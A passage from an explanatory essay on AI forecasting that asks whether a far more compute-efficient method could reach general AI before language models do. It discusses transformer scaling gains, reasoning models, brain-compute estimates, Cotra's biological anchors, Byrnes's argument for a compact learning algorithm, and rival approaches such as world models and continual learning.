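The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any increase in compute into parameters. With ten times the compute, developers would use about five times as many parameters but less than twice as much text. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that the increase should be split about equally between the two, and demonstrated this with the model Chinchilla. According to a formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues, the two rules are equally good at about 10^19 FLOP, but the new one reduces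 the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and would reduce it by a factor of more than 40 at 10^25 FLOP.

For a leading model in 2023, the paper estimates a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rebalancing 3.7 and everything else 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the paper measures their shares on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the move to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain, and adding the Chinchilla rebalancing brings the share to 88%.

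### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments described by Epoch AI stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends a curve across about five powers of ten. A small error in the slope can change the result greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the curve fixed at a point they had measured, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their own total has also changed, and another version of it is 6,930.

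The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Thousands of researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, while very few people have tried to scale up LSTMs. With better settings, the LSTM might scale better than the paper suggests. In a similar case, researchers long believed that a simple procedure for adjusting a transformer's parameters was far worse than its successor, until somebody found settings that closed most of the gap. However, a 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper curve for transformers, so the result doesn't rest on one set of experiments.

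The share of the gain credited to each change looks more reliable than the total. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two large changes accounted for most of the gain under every variation they tried. But they took their estimates of gains from data from other people's work and left them out of the 3,360, so this finding covers only progress in model design and training rules. Their study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

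If the finding is right, some measured progress is the delayed benefit of an old idea. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers with one later improvement. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but doesn't rise compared with ordinary transformers, because the method hasn't changed. A forecaster who sees the 63% figure might conclude that the field keeps finding better algorithms, when developers are only spending more on the same one.

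### A large advance can look minor in small tests

On these curves, a researcher who compared the two designs at 10^13 FLOP in 2017 would have found no difference. A design with an even steeper curve could look worse than a transformer in every affordable test and still beat it by a factor of thousands at full scale. Such a design may already exist in a forgotten paper. Unlike in chess, where nobody found the method that needed less compute, a researcher could find this one, test it and discard it.

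Small tests also make some ideas look better than they are. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many innovations that look good at small scale and fail at large scale. A company therefore can't simply pay for a huge training run for every idea that disappoints in a small one.

The slope of the curve is a better guide than any single result, and estimating it takes little computing power. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight graphics processors of a type first sold in 2017, and they clearly showed the transformer's advantage growing with scale. The researchers already knew which design would win, and a slope measured on small models can change at larger sizes. Still, training a new method at several sizes and checking whether it gains on the transformer as it grows is a good way to look for an early sign of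 a shortcut. "What rivals to language models are researchers betting on, and how have they done?" covers the current candidates.

### Was the transformer unexpected?

Eight researchers, mostly at Google, introduced the transformer in 2017 using familiar ingredients. Translation programs had used *attention*, the mechanism for looking back at earlier words, since about 2014, usually as an addition to an LSTM or a similar network. The researchers kept the attention, removed the rest of the old design, and presented the result as a better way to translate. Hardly anyone predicted that it would become the main route to general AI, and no roadmap of the time gave a date for reaching general AI with LSTMs.

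The immediate improvement from the transformer was large but not astonishing. The smaller transformer in the original paper was trained with about 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and translated English into German better than any earlier system. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, had used about 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, 23 times as much. A 23-fold reduction equals about six years of progress at the rate Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition, and about three years at Ho's rate. Both are less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

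The answer changes if we credit the transformer with its later gains. All the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues counted gave a combined gain of about 9.5-fold in eleven years. At that pace, the transformer's 352-fold gain would have taken nearly thirty years. But that gain grew over the six years after 2017 as companies paid for larger training runs, and anyone following the field could watch it happen. The transformer is probably the closest thing to a shortcut in AI since 2012, and observers still had several years of warning between the first paper and models that could hold a conversation.

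### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Its developers train it with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and an automatic procedure strengthens whatever led to good results.

People outside OpenAI had some notice that it might train models to reason in written steps. Researchers showed in 2022 that language models did better on hard problems when they wrote out their steps, and by late 2023 journalists were reporting on a secret reasoning project at OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, explains that GPT-4's skill at using written steps prompted the company to train models directly for that skill.

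The new training method also depended on the language models it improved. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already solves some problems, by luck or skill, because otherwise there is no success to reinforce. Millidge notes that language models had become good enough for this, so the new training worked partly because of better data. Epoch AI suggests that the same training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Reasoning models needed something the established programme had already produced, just as AlphaFold 2 needed the archive of solved protein structures.

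Ho and a colleague estimate that early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. That equals one to two years of ordinary progress, depending on which estimate of the yearly rate is right. The models also cost much more to run, because they write so much before answering.

Reasoning models may nevertheless have changed the pace. Epoch combines many tests into an index of AI ability, and found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, in data up to December 2025. April is five months before o1 came out, so either the estimated date is imprecise or something else contributed. A faster trend is also more gradual than a jump, since at nearly double the old speed, AI would take about eleven years to get ten years ahead of the old trend.

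### DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. Many commentators concluded that a small company had found a way around expensive scaling, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

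Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an essay that month that V3 was roughly on the existing trend. He wrote that the cost of a given level of ability had been falling roughly fourfold a year, and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. He put the training cost of Anthropic's comparable model at a few tens of millions of dollars, so V3 was perhaps five times cheaper to train.

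Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for restricting chip exports to China, but his argument holds up. If efficiency improves 3 to 10 times a year, a delay of seven to ten months should cut costs by a factor of about 2 to 7. The $5.6 million also excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying chips. Epoch AI adds that DeepSeek's quick progress is easier to explain if its developers used a lot of distillation.

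R1 wouldn't have counted as a shortcut even with a larger saving, because it was a transformer trained in much the same way as its rivals. People who didn't know how fast costs were already falling mistook a normal year's progress for a break in the trend, and anyone who counts shortcuts from headlines will do the same.

### Does OpenAI's error curve show jumps?

In November 2026 OpenAI published how well its models predict text after pretraining alone. It used *log-perplexity*, the same kind of error as in the formulas above, but measured on a different text (OpenAI's own internal code). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76.

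The improvement was very uneven. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It started to improve with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2.

OpenAI's focus on reasoning explains part of the flat stretch. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* describes how the company built GPT-5 by expanding the later stages of training instead of starting another enormous pre-training run. Reasoning was the largest new idea of the period, but it doesn't show up on the curve at all because, as OpenAI acknowledges, writing out steps greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

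The flat stretch may also be partly due to measurement error. OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the scores don't correct for this. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so a better model that uses them could get the same score as a worse model that uses shorter ones. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits it had little text to test on.

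The fall in 2026 looks most like a jump. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in small part to AI doing some of the work. This explanation doesn't separate the effect of a new method from that of a bigger budget. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on the same text, close to the score of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes a secret breakthrough at OpenAI somewhat less likely.

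Even a smooth curve wouldn't guarantee smooth progress in what models can do. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year before groundbreaking results began with the model that scored 0.76. Nobody knew beforehand that this would happen at that score. Mowshowitz accepts the account but questions whether the lower error caused the results, since almost everything else about the models was improving too. Outsiders would need to know how much compute went into each model on the curve to separate the effect of a new idea from that of extra spending, and OpenAI's post doesn't give those figures.

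## How much better than today's methods could a method be?

The human brain is the main reason to think a much better method exists. A person can learn to do skilled work after hearing far fewer words than a large language model reads in training, and on common estimates the person's brain also does far less calculation. A computer program that learned in the same way should be able to match the brain. The size of the improvement over today's methods depends on figures that nobody knows very precisely.

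### One lifetime against one training run

In 2020 Joe Carlsmith wrote a report on the brain's computing power for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOPS would be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. There are about 10^9 seconds in 32 years, so a brain working at that speed from birth to the early thirties would do

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

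The largest training run with a published estimate was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI put it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times as much.

The most uncertain number in this calculation is the brain's speed. Neurons don't do arithmetic, so Carlsmith had to judge how much computation each signal between them might be equivalent to, and his plausible range ran from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS. The estimate for Grok 4 could also be wrong by a factor of a few, and companies may since have done larger training runs without disclosing them. The choice of 32 years matters much less, because stopping at 18 would reduce the total by less than half.

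| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOPS) | Total over 10^9 seconds (FLOP) | Grok 4's training compute in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Carlsmith's low end) | 10^22 | 50,000 times as much |
| 10^15 (his central figure) | 10^24 | 500 times as much |
| 10^17 (his high end) | 10^26 | 5 times as much |
| 10^18 (simulating neurons and their connections) | 10^27 | Half as much |
| 10^22 (also simulating currents within neurons) | 10^31 | One 20,000th as much |

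The last two speeds come from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for brain emulation. They are much higher because simulating an object usually takes more work than doing the object's job. A program that modelled every circuit in a pocket calculator would do far more arithmetic than the calculator does. The case for a large saving in compute therefore assumes that thinking doesn't depend on most of the brain's biological detail, which is probably true, though nobody has shown it.

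Ordinary progress would close even the 500-fold gap in under six years at the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, and in under three at Ho's later guess of tenfold. A jump equal to that many years of progress would not count as a discontinuity. But Grok 4 was not general AI, so the true gap could be larger. If language models needed 10^29 FLOP to reach general AI, a method as efficient as the brain would need 100,000 times less compute, a saving equal to five to ten years of progress at the same rates.

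### Words heard and words read

The gap in data is wider. Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day takes in about 12 million words a year, or 230 million by age 20. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion word fragments. At three-quarters of a word per fragment, that is 27 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many as the person takes in by 20.

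Both numbers in this comparison are also rough. A child in a quiet home may hear only a quarter as many words, and most leading companies no longer publish how much text they train on. If a model is trained on 10 to 100 trillion fragments, the ratio could be from about 30,000 to a million.

A language model uses part of the extra text to learn more than any one person does, including dozens of languages and a good deal of law, medicine and programming. People also learn from their senses as well as from language. By one estimate, the senses take in about 10^9 bits a second, which over twenty years of waking life comes to hundreds of times more than the text used for Qwen3. But most of that information is repetition, because a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. Nearly all of it is also visual, and people born blind learn to reason as well as anyone else, so sight is unlikely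 to explain why people need so much less text.

If current scaling formulas hold, making a model as large as the brain would close very little of the 100,000-fold gap in data with today's training methods. The brain has around 10^14 synapses, about a hundred times the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model, and larger models do reach a given error with less text. But the formula DeepMind fitted for Chinchilla predicts that even an infinitely large model would need about a quarter of Chinchilla's text to reach the same error, and a later refit by other researchers gives about a seventh. These formulas come from much smaller models, so they may not hold for one the size of a brain.

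Perhaps the difference lies in how the network learns. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, a proposal by the writer Gwern Branwen, suggests that the brain is like an extremely oversized network trained with very large, noisy adjustments. Such a network would perform poorly until late in training and memorise little, but would eventually find a solution that applied very widely. If he is right, short tests would make the method look worse than it is.

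A method that learns from less data may not need less compute. If a person takes in 100,000 times fewer words than a model but does only 500 times less calculation, the brain does about 200 times as much calculation per word as the model. A program might save data by processing each sentence many times or by simulating situations that are not in its data, and both take compute. A data-efficient method might therefore still need a data centre, even if it could learn subjects that little has been written about.

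### Did evolution do some of the training?

A newborn brain already has a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and an adult who learns a new skill also has decades of experience. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours largely because of what they already know about roads, objects and other people.

A 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues shows how much prior knowledge can matter. They took a simple video game with ladders, spikes and keys, and redrew it so that players couldn't recognise the objects. With the main visual cues hidden, people took more than 20 minutes to finish the game, compared with less than two for the original. The same kind of change made little difference to a learning program on a smaller version of the game, because the program had no built-in information about what objects such as ladders are for. The experiment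 shows that comparing people with an untrained program exaggerates how good the human learning method is, though it doesn't separate what people inherit from what they learn as children.

The size of the genome limits how much information evolution can have built into the brain. Human DNA has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. A language model with a trillion parameters takes up at least a terabyte, more than a thousand times as much. Evolution therefore can't have stored anything like a trained language model in our genes. It could have stored a layout for the brain, some instincts and a very good rule for learning.

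If the learning rule matters most, evolution's work was more like research than training. Using the rule would then take one lifetime's compute, and evolution's far larger total would be the compute needed to find it by blind trial. Modern chess software similarly takes little compute to run but a lot to develop.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra used both ends of this range in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, usually known as *Bio Anchors*. She wanted to know when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* defines this as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". The definition is about AI's effects, but an AI that could do nearly all skilled intellectual work would very likely meet it.

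Each of Cotra's anchors is a guess, based on biology, at how much compute the training would need. She weighted each one by how likely she thought it was to be right.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up, about 10^24 FLOP before adjustments | 5% |
| Short tasks | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
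| Medium tasks | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long tasks | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

She gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these would be enough. The length of the tasks matters because a network needs a huge number of attempts, and an attempt that lasts a week takes far more compute than one that lasts a second.

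Cotra then estimated how fast better methods would cut the requirement, how fast chips would get cheaper and how much companies would spend. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17. Companies have already trained models with far more computation than the unadjusted lifetime figure without producing general AI. So if Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation is about right, the lifetime amount is enough only for a method nobody has yet found. The lifetime anchor in effect describes a shortcut, and Cotra gave it 5% of the weight.

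### Do the anchors say anything about when?

Holden Karnofsky, then running Open Philanthropy, found the report useful even though he didn't expect anyone to build AI in the way it modelled. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he treats the estimates as limits. If an expensive method would work and somebody could afford it by a certain year, a cheaper method can only bring the date forward. On Cotra's figures, a company could afford by 2060 to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take enormous amounts of computation to attempt even once. By 2100, it could afford as much computation as all animals in history have done.

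From this he estimated the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He said a breakthrough in algorithms, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could bring it much sooner, but he saw no particular reason to expect an entirely different paradigm within 15 years.

These limits hold only if the compute-heavy route would work. Karnofsky accepts that some tasks may be impossible to learn by any amount of trial and error, or that people may struggle to set up the training. Evolution did produce intelligence once, but that may have been luck. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, however rarely it does so elsewhere.

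Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this whole approach tells us almost nothing about timing. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he explains why through an imaginary conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain does about 10^13 operations a second, predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and expected human-level AI at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive around then.

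Yudkowsky says the arrival date of general AI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the available compute. Since a better understanding of intelligence reduces the compute needed, a forecast that leaves out gains in understanding could be wrong by decades.

He is also confident that a good enough designer could build a mind as capable as a human one that uses fewer operations per second than the brain. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do huge numbers of things at once. A chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another, and some problems take far fewer operations to solve that way. Neurons are also noisy, so they need extra operations to calculate exactly. He also notes that the brain uses about half a million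 times the theoretical minimum energy for its computation, and takes this as a sign that evolution doesn't produce efficient designs.

The argument from speed is the best of these, although it doesn't show how much of thinking would benefit. The argument from energy is weaker. Pumping ions across a membrane can waste energy without adding steps to the calculation, so a brain with poor hardware could still have an excellent learning method.

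Alexander asks Yudkowsky why ignorance about methods should make Cotra's forecast too late, when Moravec's was too early. Yudkowsky answers that Moravec counted the compute needed to run a mind but forgot the much larger amount needed to train one. Cotra did count training, which removes one known reason for her date to be too early but doesn't show that a new paradigm is close.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky quoted passages from Yudkowsky that give the impression that Cotra's report assumes modern machine learning will produce transformative AI, and said this mischaracterised the report. Both men think somebody could find a method that needs less compute, so they are closer on that point than their argument suggests. But a limit on how late AI will arrive doesn't help us judge how likely it is to arrive early, so Yudkowsky's criticism holds on the question of a shortcut.

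Events since then have partly supported each side. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra with foreseeing the boom in scaling but says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Most people in the debate now expect general AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. By that standard, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, but forecasts have moved mainly because language models improved so fast. One likely reason for Cotra's error is that she expected better methods to halve the compute needed every two or three years, while Ho and colleagues' estimate implies halving about every eight months. This faster progress came on the known route, and the different technique Yudkowsky expected has not appeared.

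### Byrnes's compact learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes the most detailed recent case for a shortcut in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. In his view, companies are making up for this with huge amounts of compute and engineering, and language models will never reach general AI at any scale.

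Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he thinks it is more or less one general learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to add to them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people with the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that a very powerful learning method exists that can be described fairly briefly, and that nobody has yet worked it out.

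Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run the method at human speed and also train it from scratch. He expects training to need at least 1,000 times less compute than language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so on that estimate the new method would take 2 × 10^22 or less. Ten H100s, which are common data-centre chips, could do that much in a little over three weeks at full speed. Spread over 10^9 seconds (about 30 years), that compute averages 2 × 10^13 FLOPS. This is close to Moravec's old figure for the brain and 50 times below Carlsmith's central one, so Byrnes is relying on a low estimate of how much computation the brain does.

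Memory may be a bigger problem for the single graphics card. A copy of the brain with one byte for each of its 10^14 synapses would fill the memory of about 3,000 of the best gaming cards. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* makes a similar objection about how fast chips can move data, and doubts that anyone with one or two graphics cards could do anything dangerous. But the brain may use its synapses wastefully. Language models small enough for one card already hold more facts than most people know, so a program might need far fewer connections than a brain.

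Other commenters question whether the core is simple. One suggests that the brain may combine something like 20 separate innovations, because evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful. Researchers who found a few of these innovations would get a weaker or more expensive AI first, and others would have time to notice. The same commenter admits that one of the 20 could account for most of the value. Another commenter points out that engineers copying a finished steam engine piece by piece might get nothing to move until they added the last part, even though its inventors had improved it gradually.

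Byrnes replies that partial versions of the new method will exist but won't impress anyone, because language models will already do everything those versions can. He thinks almost all of the work comes before the method does anything useful that a language model can't. The section "How much time would a shortcut save?" discusses how quickly the method would improve after that.

Another objection is that researchers may already have found the core. One commenter cites Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience, as saying that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". A few simple rules for adjusting a large network might seem too crude to be the answer only because we know how they work, while the brain still seems mysterious. This would fit the history of deep learning quite well, but it doesn't explain why people need so much less data. Nobody has a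 general learning program that could absorb eighteen years of ordinary experience and then learn to drive in thirty hours.

### Why a better method might stay undiscovered

A learning method that fits in the genome could still take a very long time to find. Byrnes himself says that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, after decades of work and billions of dollars. None has produced a simulation with a practical use. As one of his critics notes, a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers still took many years to develop one.

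Byrnes concedes that overdue breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare. His examples of ideas that people could have had much earlier include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and an improved baseball bat. Hardly anyone had been working full-time on better suitcases, whereas thousands of well-paid people are looking for better ways to train AI. He also compares the missing algorithm to the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a $1 million prize and might have a short proof. The comparison supports his claim that simple answers can be hard to find, but it gives no reason to expect one soon.

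The long search counts for less if earlier researchers lacked the computers to test their ideas. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that a human brain's computation over a lifetime is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. University groups will for the first time be able to afford many experiments on that scale. Partly for this reason, the commenter gives about a 20% chance of general AI within ten years even if progress with language models stalls.

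Companies may have little reason to look for other methods while scaling still works. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that the leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm until they need one, and will then try the proposals they already have. He also uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law to estimate how soon another idea as important as the transformer might arrive. Nine years after the last such idea, the rule gives an even chance of another within nine years and a 25% chance within three. The estimate is very rough because it uses one gap between discoveries to predict the next. Such an idea also might not be enough to catch up with language models, which have had nine years of development and enormous spending since the transformer.

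Byrnes guesses that his new paradigm will take 5 to 25 years from 2025, and he doubts that anyone will manage it in under five. Even if he is right about everything else, such a method would probably arrive too late to count as a shortcut relative to a roadmap in which language models reach general AI by 2030. But it could easily arrive ten years ahead of a roadmap date in the 2040s.

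## What rivals to language models are researchers betting on, and how have they done?

Byrnes bases his case on the brain and has no working system to point to. Other researchers have left leading AI companies to build rivals to language models, and investors have given them billions of dollars. None of these has come close to general AI yet, and two widely reported claims of a far more efficient method look much weaker on inspection.

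### Do researchers expect scaling to be enough?

The Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* covers both sides of the dispute over whether scaling is enough. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, said before leaving that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers". His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised about $3 billion without publishing its method.

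The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since at least 2022 that general AI will need new architectures. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes a remark by OpenAI's chief executive as a sign that insiders are coming round. Altman said he would bet on there being another architecture to find, with as big a gain as transformers had over LSTMs, and that he would use AI to look for it. ("Does AI that does research make a shortcut more likely?" takes up that idea.)

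In the quote Marcus uses, Altman bets that a large improvement exists, but he doesn't say that general AI depends on it. Someone can expect language models to reach general AI within a few years and also expect somebody to find a better design. A gain like the transformer's wouldn't necessarily be a shortcut either, since the transformer was worth only a few years of progress at first. Marcus is right that scaling has not led to general AI, but few roadmaps for language models included it by 2026.

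Supporters of scaling can point to recent results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test how efficiently a system picks up a new skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Language models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only about 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. A third version of the test, made of interactive puzzles, came out in March 2026, and the best model scored about 0.5%. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under standard conditions, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

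Developers got these results by making models larger, using much more reinforcement learning and letting models work for longer on each problem, so LeCun could still be right about pure scaling. But the known approach now includes those additions, and it was still improving quickly in late 2026. *Transformer* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and argues that language models may reach general AI before any alternative is ready.

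### A survey and a wager

In the best-known poll on this question, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce general AI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", as reported in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

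About two-thirds of those surveyed worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If general AI attracted a similar share, the result is 76% of roughly 150 to 260 people. Digital Journal presented it as a sign that most academics in the field appeared to back LeCun, but a sample like this can't show that.

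The survey question covered all current approaches, not just language models, but it was only about scaling them up. Someone who thought that scaling plus one modest new idea would be enough could reasonably have answered "unlikely". The survey also came too early to reflect most of the progress from reasoning models, and the question wasn't about whether a different method would reach general AI sooner. The result is therefore decent evidence that many academics doubted pure scaling in early 2025, but very weak evidence for a shortcut.

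Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a wager with clearer terms. Frankle wins if "a Transformer-like model" still holds the best results on most tests of language processing on 1 January 2027; otherwise, Rush wins. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market, gave Frankle a 64% chance in April 2026, up from 56% the previous August. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* stood at 90% in February 2025, though with only 16 forecasters.

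Frankle will almost certainly win, because the leading models whose designs are public still use attention. The main uncertainty is how to count hybrids such as Jamba, from the Israeli company AI21, which keep some attention layers and replace the others. Attention compares every word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Many researchers have tried to replace it with something that needs less computation, and Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) review these designs and where they might overtake pure transformers.

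A 2024 experiment led by Nvidia compared these options fairly by training models with 8 billion parameters on the same text, up to 3.5 trillion word fragments. A design called Mamba-2, which has no attention, matched the transformer on many tests but was worse at copying from its input and learning from examples in it. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests by an average of 2.65 points, which is a useful refinement but nowhere near a shortcut to general AI.

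Another market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, stood at 51% in February 2026. The other 49% includes futures in which language models stall and a successor arrives long after the roadmap's date, so it doesn't measure the chance of a shortcut.

### World models and learning by trial and error

A *world model* predicts how a situation will change, rather than predicting text as a language model does. It can often predict what will happen if somebody takes a particular action. A robot with a good world model could simulate several actions and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

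LeCun's version is called JEPA, for joint embedding predictive architecture. In training, the program sees part of a video and predicts a compressed summary of the missing part instead of every pixel. This lets it ignore details nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, on more than a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm using it succeeded 65–80% of the time at picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them where it was told to.

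That is very little robot data, so the result supports LeCun's claim that such systems can learn efficiently. But Transformer notes that planning with world models still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun hopes to extend it to abstract goals, such as launching a product in a new market, and his company AMI Labs raised about $1 billion for this in early 2026. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers, so LeCun is betting mainly against predicting words and pixels. If he is right, companies that already train large transformers could adopt much of his method. Google DeepMind is already developing large world models.

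A second group wants AI to learn almost entirely by reinforcement learning, rather than starting from a language model, as reasoning models do. The best evidence for this approach is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and within 24 hours of playing against itself it could beat a leading program at each game. David Silver, who led that work, has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in 2026.

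AlphaZero could play millions of games very quickly, and each one ended in a clear result. Most skilled work has neither advantage. DeepMind also used about 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, so the method replaced human data with a lot of compute. Learning from experience in the real world is slow. People learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer. A world model might reduce the trial and error needed, but so far these rivals need far more experience than people do, which is the same weakness their supporters criticise in language models.

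### Continual learning

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can use new information in its current input, but loses it when the conversation ends or the text grows too long. Developers can update the parameters with new examples, but this takes a lot of data and compute and can damage older abilities, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Supporters of continual learning want a model that learns lasting skills from experience while people use it.

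Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, is a convert to the search for alternatives. According to *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, he thought in 2024 that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last thing needed for general AI, which might arrive in 2025. He then saw models improve on tests much faster than they became reliable at unfamiliar work. Researchers were training models on tasks much like the ones they used to test them, so high scores didn't guarantee that a model could handle other kinds of tasks.

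Tworek founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pre-training for Google's Gemini models. News reports in January 2026 said the company was seeking to raise between $500 million and $1 billion. Tworek wants to build the ability to learn into the architecture, so that a model can determine which experiences to keep and how to connect them with what it has already learned. He doesn't think this requires abandoning transformers. Anil says a design that is better in theory is useless if it runs badly on real chips. This is a serious obstacle for any rival, because today's chips and software suit transformers very well.

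Tworek has a good argument that current models lack something important, and he has unusually direct knowledge of how they work. But his earlier forecast of general AI in 2025 was wrong, and a convincing account of what is missing doesn't show how hard it will be to add. The company's case still rests mainly on the failings of current models.

### Reasoning without words

A reasoning model writes out its working one word fragment at a time, reducing a large set of internal numbers to each fragment and then reading the fragment back in. In *latent reasoning*, the model keeps the numbers and processes them repeatedly, turning them into an answer only at the end. This could save a lot of computation, and the numbers might represent several possible solutions at once.

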